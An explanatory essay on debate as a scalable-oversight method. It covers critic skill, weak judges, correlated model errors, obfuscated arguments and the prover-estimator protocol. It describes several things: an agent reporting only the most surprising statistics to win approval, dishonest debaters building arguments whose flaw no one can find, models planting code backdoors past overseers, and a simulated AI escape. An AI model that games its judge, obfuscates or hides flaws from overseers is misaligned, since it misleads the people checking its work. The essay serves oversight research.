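# Whether an opposing AI critic finds the flaws it is rewarded for exposing

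## What debate assumes about the critic

Debate is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results a person cannot reliably check alone. One model, the proposer, gives an answer, and another, the critic, looks for flaws in it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether to accept the answer. That verdict determines the reward for both models. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems with more knowledge or speed than the people supervising them.

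The need for a critic comes from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning, a model's several outputs for the same task are each scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score some tasks, by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code, but other tasks have no such check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up only the most surprising one. A reviewer who reads the finished paper sees a clean result and approves it, which teaches the agent to do the same again. The paper is then a convincing error, meaning that it is wrong but the judge would accept it unless somebody exposed the flaw.

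### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving a second AI system the job of exposing flaws. In the original game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the human might choose it without hearing more. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each objection brings up a fact that the human had not considered.

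Much of the later work gives the two models different jobs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposer that writes a large change to a software project and a critic that reviews it. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function's execution on that input, the critic disputes one library call, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human can check that last claim in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

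Debate reduces the judge's work because the judge follows one line of argument instead of all of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate the moves can still tell which of two professionals is better by watching a single game to the end. But one game is good evidence only when both players are strong. If the code reviewer never questions the library call, the debate ends in favor of the faulty code.

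### One round of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the scoring.

1. The proposer reads the problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
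2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. In some runs the proposer then writes a rebuttal.
4. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything visible and judges whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample its verdict eight times.
5. The share of verdicts in the proposer's favour is the proposer's reward, r. The critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
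6. Training updates the model on the strength of these rewards. The judge stays as it was.

A single model played both proposer and critic, under different prompts. This is self-play, the technique used to train the strongest Go programs. As the model improves in one role, it faces a harder opponent in the other.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results of debate training, not to set the reward. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for a proposer that trained against the judge with no critic and 77.3% for one that trained directly on the correct answers. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, while accuracy without a critic fell as training went on. However, apart from penalties for exceeding the word limit or breaking the required format, the critic's reward depended only on the verdict, so a spurious critique,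 one that names no real flaw, received the same reward as an accurate one if it led to the same verdict.

### Optimal play and trained play

The case for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A proposer with a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the critic needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds and both sides play as well as possible, false answers lose, so the proposer does best by telling the truth. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

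The condition about playing as well as possible is easy to pass over, and a little notation shows how much depends on it. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after answer x and critique y, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Against an optimal critic, the answer x wins only if

H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible critique y.

A trained critic produces one critique, c(x), and the answer x wins whenever H(q, x, c(x)) = 1. Many answers might survive this critique but fail against another that the critic did not make. The research group Arcadia Alignment describes the ideal as a proposer that gives the answer that scores best against the strongest critique. In training, however, the proposer learns to do well against the critiques the critic actually makes.

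The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Given enough rounds, a judge limited to quick computations can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed solutions can settle problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

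Even the paper's experiment is closer to optimal play than to training. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. One player always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate. Instead of training the players, Irving and colleagues used a search program that had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The result therefore supports the central claim for strong players in a very simple game, but leaves open whether a learned critic would play that well. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Amodei and Irving wrote that debate is not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

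Game theorists describe the end point of such training as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims that a developer would have to support before relying on debate. The first is that the models give mostly correct answers at equilibrium. The second is that training has reached that equilibrium or come close. When training stops producing improvement, this shows only a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either model. A very different way of criticising might still win far more often, and the critic may never have come close to trying it.

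Proofs about equilibrium also differ in what they assume about the critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their protocol, for every dishonest proposer there is a critic that beats it on average, but the winning strategy can depend on what the proposer does. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for the same class of problems, in which the critic can follow one prescribed procedure and win with high probability against any dishonest proposer. They argue that this kind of equilibrium is much easier to train for, which seems plausible, although their results are theoretical and don't include training runs.

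*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is, its authors say, the first formal study of learning through debate. They found that small amounts of noise in the verifier's feedback can disproportionately damage what the learner acquires, and that having the debaters compete is sometimes worse than having them cooperate.

There is also a negative experiment, though I would not lean on it. -->

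## Whether the critic is skilled enough to find the flaw

Training can reinforce an objection only if the critic can produce it. A natural measure of that ability is critic recall, the share of flawed answers in which the critic identifies a real flaw. A critic's recall depends on whose answers it is reading. Suppose a proposer gives 20 convincing wrong answers in every 100 and the critic exposes 60% of them, so eight get past the judge. A better proposer might give only 10, but if those are subtle enough that the critic exposes just 20% of them, eight still get past.

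The critic also has to notice flaws that the judge would miss. Otherwise it adds nothing, even if it scores well on a benchmark.

### Critics that helped human readers

Some of the earliest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Human labelers then received a passage, a question about it and a short summary that answered the question, and listed as many flaws in the summary as they could. The model wrote some of the summaries. A person wrote the others, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect.

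Some labelers worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from the model, which the researchers had stripped of duplicates and sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. The person who planted a flaw could check whether a labeler had found it. With an ordinary summary, it is hard to know whether extra critiques point to real flaws or labelers have accepted bad suggestions. Labelers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without help (each ±5 points). The share of critiques that the summary's writer considered valid was nearly the same (71% with help, 73% without), so the model wasn't just getting people to write more complaints.

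Human readers who had the critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The critic was a 2022 model whose critiques were substantially less helpful than human ones, so the 45% is weak evidence of what current critics would catch. The experiment does show that a model can point out flaws that a person would have missed, which was not obvious at the time. However, it did not test the critic against an opponent, because nobody had trained the summarizer to get past the critic.

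### When the proposer improves too

Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different capability. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even when a labeler had found a flaw, the models had more trouble criticizing summaries written by stronger models. But as models became more capable, their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize. Large models were more likely than small ones to write a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries.

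That is encouraging for self-play, but Saunders and colleagues were cautious. They found the trend less clear on synthetic tasks such as addition and alphabetizing, had no strong reason to think it was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold once both the answering and critiquing models were trained with reinforcement learning. The last doubt seems the most important, because a larger model makes subtler errors as a side effect of making fewer, whereas debate training gives a proposer more reward for the errors its critic misses.

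Newer models show the same dependence on relative skill. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to very hard mathematics problems, compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as checkers of one another's work. All three identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' responses. These models are now out of date, but there is no obvious reason to expect a different pattern in their successors. A critic that is less skilled than its proposer may contribute little, even if it would have been considered very capable a year earlier.

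### What a weaker judge gains from the critic

Experiments closer to debate give the proposer and critic equal ability and make the judge weaker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The proposer wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, stated whether it agreed and why. Both could then give rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. The researchers did not train any of the models on debate.

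They scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything looks accurate when most answers are right. For one class of answers, say the wrong ones, precision P is the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are justified, and recall R is the share of wrong answers to which the judge gives that verdict. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer in a set where 60% are right has an accuracy of 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones.

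The paper covers five pairings of models on code and logic. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds three on mathematics. These are the macro-F1 scores of the judges when they saw the answer only, when they also read the proposer's defense of it, and when they read a full debate:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
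| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
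| Math | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. But with simpler instructions, the larger Qwen judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, so 7 to 16 points is a fairer range for the gain on those three pairings.

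Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. On the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed roughly the same. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the proposer to repeat it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The debaters in these tests were untrained, however, and rebuttals might still be useful during training.

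Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the successful pairings, judges who had read the critic came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. In the gpt-oss pairing for code, the critic was slightly worse than a judge who saw only the answer, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic. The critics in the failed pairings, like those in the successful ones, were considerably better at checking solutions than at producing them, but their judges could check about equally well.

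To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 91% of transcripts with a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of transcripts without a critic but only 16–31% of those with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

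The condition on the critic's skill is convincing, almost as a matter of logic, but the condition on checking is less so. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues split the judges' recall by whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pairing, one of the successes, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, a larger drop than for either of the unsuccessful pairings. Some of that drop is a selection effect, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but it's still hard to reconcile with a judge that verifies nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping", which would mean that they accept the critic's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

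Five pairings also give little basis for separating the two explanations. Both conditions held in three cases and both failed in two, and the successes involved generally more capable models. The paper counts the gpt-oss pairing as a success on mathematics because debate beat consultancy, but the judge did equally well with the answer alone. Debate there only avoided the harm of letting the proposer argue unopposed. The smaller Qwen judge did worse after a full debate than with no discussion. The three large gains on code and logic remain against either baseline.

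A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced between acceptance and rejection, which might overstate the benefit of debate. The authors recalculated with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, and the three gains on code and logic were still 13 to 14 points. The reader also objected that this isn't really adversarial debate, and the authors agreed. Their critic could endorse the answer, so its choice to endorse or attack was itself a signal to the judge. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer would attack correct solutions too. The judge would then have to tell real objections from spurious ones without that signal, and these experiments don't measure how well it would do so.

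### When the gap in skill widens

The judges in those pairings were weaker than the debaters, but not dramatically so. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as an overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and its adversary has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

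p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model had separate ratings for how well it played as overseer and as adversary, along with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers then fitted lines that predict skill in each role from general ability.

One of their four games, Backdoor Code, resembles the critic's job. The adversary alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one input the adversary has chosen, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains a backdoor. As general ability rose, adversaries improved faster than overseers because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to escape detection than one from a weak model, which differs from what Saunders and colleagues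 found for summaries. Engels and colleagues say their backdoors were often obvious to humans, so the game may have been too easy to show any advantage stronger models have in hiding them.

Engels and colleagues use a version of debate in which the overseer is the judge, so their results are more informative about the judge's skill than the critic's. Judges improved as general ability increased. Debaters did not get better at winning, which the team considers promising for oversight.

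They also estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points if developers could bridge it in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. Success falls further as the gap grows. According to a blog post by Subhash, Josh and David, the paper's three first authors, the chance of winning drops to around zero beyond roughly 1,000 points.

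The 51.7% for debate is far higher than the figures for the other games here, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates. The numbers are also rough, because the general ratings of the models tested spanned only 274 points (1103 to 1377), so the 400-point estimates extend the fitted lines well past the data. It is plausible that oversight gets harder as the gap widens, but much less clear how quickly it gets harder in debate with trained models.

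### When a weak critic is worse than none

*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a weak critic did damage. The study looked at automated machine learning, in which a program searches for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each of eight rounds, a language model commented on the results so far and chose which of 96 configurations to try next. The program kept the best configuration it had found. As a control, the researchers ran the same search with random choices and no critic.

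With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets, as measured by AUC, the probability that the predictive model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was typically about 0.03 lower, and in the worst case it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Stronger critics generally did less harm, although a 70-billion-parameter model still did slightly worse than random search on five of six datasets. The harm also largely disappeared when the search was allowed 20 rounds and 250 configurations.

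Systematic errors by the critic did more harm than scattered ones. The researchers deliberately corrupted the choices of a good search strategy. Replacing good choices with random ones lowered AUC by less than 0.005, even when every choice was random. Choices that consistently pointed away from good configurations hurt performance substantially, though on most datasets only once they were made in 60% to 90% of the rounds.

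A simple model accounts for this. Suppose that with probability q the critic gives good advice, worth as much as m random tries. With probability β it gives misleading advice that wastes the round, and otherwise its advice amounts to one random try. Over T rounds, the expected number of useful tries is

T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β).

Random search gets T tries, so the critic can beat it only if q(m − 1) is greater than β. For example, if good advice is worth three random tries and comes in 20% of rounds, the critic loses once more than 40% of rounds are misleading. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Du and colleagues present the model as an idealization.

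This is limited evidence about debate, because a single model call produced both the comment and the next choice, and there was no judge. Random search also came so close to the best possible result that perfect advice could have added less than 0.01 AUC. The finding that random errors do little harm probably doesn't apply to debate either. The search keeps the best configuration it has found, whereas a judge persuaded by a spurious critique rejects a correct answer and has no saved answer to return to.

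A critic's systematic errors should, if anything, be more dangerous in debate. If the critic always misses the same kind of flaw, the proposer is rewarded each time it produces that kind, and training will make it more common. The proposer can't learn to rely on any particular flaw when the critic's misses are random.

### Flaws that related models miss together

Whether critics have such systematic gaps depends partly on how similar they are to the proposer. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the critic and proposer were the same model, and the judge came from the same family.

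Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A critic that would have given the same wrong answer is less likely to object to it. But checking an answer is a different task from choosing one, so a model might catch an error that it would have made itself.

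*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well 37 open models check answers on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The study also measured a verifier's gain, which is the share of correct answers among those it accepts minus the share among all the answers it sees. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own work and largest across families. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models wrote more similar solutions.

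This looks like a shared blind spot, but other explanations could account for some of the pattern. *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out that a lenient verifier will accept many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them. Leniency alone wouldn't explain why the same verifier does better on other families' answers, but it might do better if those families' errors are more obvious. In the *Hard2Verify* comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own responses, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's responses, so those errors may simply have been subtle.

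Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain little from checking their own answers, which is that they already checked them while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Any error left in the final answer of such a solution has already survived one check by the same model. This may help explain why their results look less hopeful for self-criticism than those of Saunders and colleagues, whose models predate this kind of reasoning. Under either explanation, a developer who uses self-play is left with the errors that the critic is badly placed to find.

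The obvious remedy is a critic from a different model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews also overlapped less. On average, both caught 46% of the errors that at least one of them caught, compared with 52% for the two Claude reviews.

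That favors mixing models, but the advantage might come from GPT-5.4's skill rather than its difference from Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song also matched reviews to planted errors with an automatic procedure that nobody checked by hand. The different models also raised their own false alarms. Among those that Song traced to gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, the most common kind was a claim that a real tool or feature did not exist.

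Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. In the runs Song combined, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96 together, but they found 85. Some errors are evidently hard for both models, which also affects any estimate of the number of missed flaws based on the overlap between critics.

A critic identical to the proposer can still find flaws. *VeriHarness* (2026), which deals with checking the work of AI agents on long tasks, gives several reasons why the same model can catch as a checker what it missed as an author. The checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they disagree, and look up a source or redo a calculation that no attempt included. Shared blind spots persist where nobody thinks to examine the claim, or where the available evidence can't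 settle it.

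## Arguments whose flaw is too costly for anyone to find

A critic can know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Extra skill may not help, because the proposer might not know where the mistake is either. An obfuscated argument is one with a flaw that neither side can find with a feasible amount of effort.

### How human debaters ran into the problem

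The problem came to light in experiments with people, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). Debaters argued before human judges about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Whenever the dishonest side found a way to win unfairly, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state their claims in a fixed format and limited each round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had gone after making the statement.

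Then the researchers found a strategy they could not fix. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends that subclaim the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected so many plausible falsehoods that its answer is easy to defend. It never needs to know which subclaims are false, so an opponent with the same knowledge can't tell either.

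Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a number too large for the debaters to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater proves that it does with a quick test. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the debaters can't reliably tell which, because if they could, they could factor the number.

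Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that depend on it. The physics arguments had no similar feature that would warn a judge. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they had been studying.

### Why "some step must be wrong" does not help the judge

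Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Nothing makes the false step stand out. A critic that can check only 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. Checking 500 steps would raise that chance to only 50%.

The critic can still truthfully say that some step must be wrong, but a critic facing a sound argument of the same length can make the same claim. In both cases, the proposer can reply that the critic should point to the error. If 20 steps are checked, all of them will be correct if the argument is sound, and all will be correct 98% of the time if it is obfuscated. A judge who began 50% confident that the argument was sound would therefore be only 50.5% confident after 20 clean checks.

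No simple judging rule solves this problem. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't show an error, the obfuscated argument wins 98% of the time. If the judge rejects every argument that the critic insists has an error somewhere, no long argument can win, and the critic learns to object to everything.

Asking for probabilities doesn't help much either. The honest critic would say each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the proposer would say 100%, and the judge would have to decide which was closer. Barnes and Christiano also drew up honest arguments for some of their physics questions. With less than half of each argument written out, there were already around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable.

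The honest side might instead persuade the judge that a flaw of this kind would be easy to find if it existed. That could work for a short proof about prime numbers. In other fields, an expert's sense that an error would have shown up by now often comes from experience with many similar cases, which is hard to turn into an argument an outsider can check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and with robust arguments, whose conclusions are wrong only if many steps are wrong. If the 1,000-step argument failed only when at least 50 steps were false, 20 random checks would find a false step about 65% of the time. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

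### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem on debate allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have had to search every possibility to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) shows that if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side can win in a number of steps proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of steps a human has to judge stays fixed, however large T is.

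In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic names one step it considers false, and the judge checks only that step. This saves the judge time, but the critic must be able to check about as many steps as the argument contains. In the 1,000-step argument, it goes through all 1,000 steps to find the false one. The theorem gives no guarantee for a critic that can check only 20.

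A second version deals with questions on which people disagree. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude any with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, the proposer predicts that three quarters of human raters would see such a flaw. If the critic stops the debate there, the judge asks a sample of raters. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the critic wins. If the critic never objects, the proposer's result stands.

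This version requires the overall result to be insensitive to small errors in the individual judgements. If the probability of a "yes" to any single question shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ, where K is a constant. An average over many judgements meets this condition easily, but a result that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses it.

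The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves none once K is about as large as the square root of T. The theorem also describes only how fast this number grows, not how large it is. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw millions of samples to settle one disputed step.

The results also assume that both models can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate the models' ability. The human judgements themselves must also be correct. The most restrictive assumption is that the proposer can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check.

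A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why that last assumption is a problem. A model may use patterns it learned in training to reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the argument. If the model's argument has 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 to justify to a human, the full version has a million steps.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only by having the proposer write out all million steps. If the proposer wrote only its own 1,000 steps, let the critic pick a doubtful one, and expanded that one alone, it would write just 2,000. But the critic would have to choose before seeing any of the expansions, and if the proposer had filled the argument with steps that neither model can evaluate, the critic would be guessing again. Without this shortcut, debate loses much of what made it attractive for very large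 problems.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the shortcut but no longer asks the critic to locate the error. The critic says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the proposer has to show where those estimates are wrong. In the terms used here, the debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers a question yes or no. The critic gives its probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and the proposer earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
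2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The protocol compares the critic's earlier probability for the claim, p, with the probability its new estimates imply, p′. If the proposer said "too low", it earns w(p′ − p) on average. If it said "too high", it earns w(p − p′), and if it said "about right", it earns nothing. The weight w grows from round to round.
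5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. Once a claim is simple enough for a person to check, a human verdict of 1 or 0 takes the place of p′.

The critic loses whatever the proposer earns, and gains whatever it loses.

In the earlier argument with one false step in 1,000, the proposer claims that the conclusion is true, and the critic correctly gives it a probability of 0. The proposer then divides the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. The critic replies that exactly one block contains an error and that it could be any of them, so each block has a 90% chance of being sound. Together, these estimates still imply a probability of 0 for the whole argument, so the critic is consistent and the proposer earns nothing.

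The proposer now picks a block and divides it into ten smaller ones. The critic gives each a 99% chance, which again matches the 90% it gave the larger block. One more division leads to single steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, and a person checks the step that the proposer picks. Suppose the proposer has said that 99.9% is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is true and it gains 0.001. In the remaining case it loses 0.999. Its average gain is

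0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

The proposer also averages zero if it says "too high". Obfuscation no longer helps the proposer, because it now has to find the error itself and can't do that any better than the critic can, while the critic only has to be suitably uncertain.

A proposer that knew which step was false could choose that step, say the critic's estimate for it was too high, and gain almost the full reward. The protocol therefore relies on the critic knowing roughly what the proposer knows. In the proof, the critic forms its estimates by repeatedly consulting the proposer's strategy. This is a reasonable way to model two copies of one system, but much less reasonable if the proposer is considerably more capable than the critic.

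### The stability condition

The protocol must also reward honest proposers, which requires their arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim then changes with probability at most ρε, however the changes are combined. If ρ is small, a low error rate in the subclaims is unlikely to change the verdict.

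Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, one bad block out of ten is enough to invalidate the conclusion, so ρ is 10 at each division.

Their main theorem has two halves. If an honest proposer can break the problem into subclaims that it knows how to answer, and the argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of rounds of division. Against any proposer, there is also a critic of limited size that holds its average reward to

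(share of answers that are correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the critic gets larger. A proposer that is always wrong earns almost nothing, so honesty pays better.

To see what happens without stability, suppose that all 1,000 steps are true, but the critic gives the same estimates as before. It assigns a probability of 0 to the conclusion, then 90%, 99% and 99.9% to smaller and smaller pieces. These estimates are consistent, so the critic loses nothing until the end, when a person confirms that the step is true and the critic loses 0.001.

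An honest critic would have agreed with the conclusion and let the proposer receive the reward in step 1. If the developer sets the rewards for arguments with ρ = 4, that reward is 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, so the critic does better by rejecting a sound argument. Setting the rewards for ρ = 10 removes this incentive, but the honest proposer then receives only 1/10,000, and it could take thousands of debates for such a small difference to affect training.

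When stability fails, the protocol may reject sound arguments, but the guarantee against false ones still holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness, not for safety. The protocol improves on earlier forms of recursive debate, in which the obfuscated argument won. But it only partly answers Barnes and Christiano's question of how to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because the critic can give the same estimates for both if both are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the answer.

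How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a proposer can make an argument stable by voting across enough independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the protocol doesn't check for independence, which becomes another condition for safety if a developer relies on voting. For example, ten studies that used the same faulty dataset would look like ten independent pieces of evidence but would fail together.

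One bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for less exact claims. That leaves cases like legal contracts, which the 2024 paper uses to motivate its work, citing misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Whether a contract is safe to sign may depend on every clause, and no proof checker can settle it.

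### Similar conditions in later work

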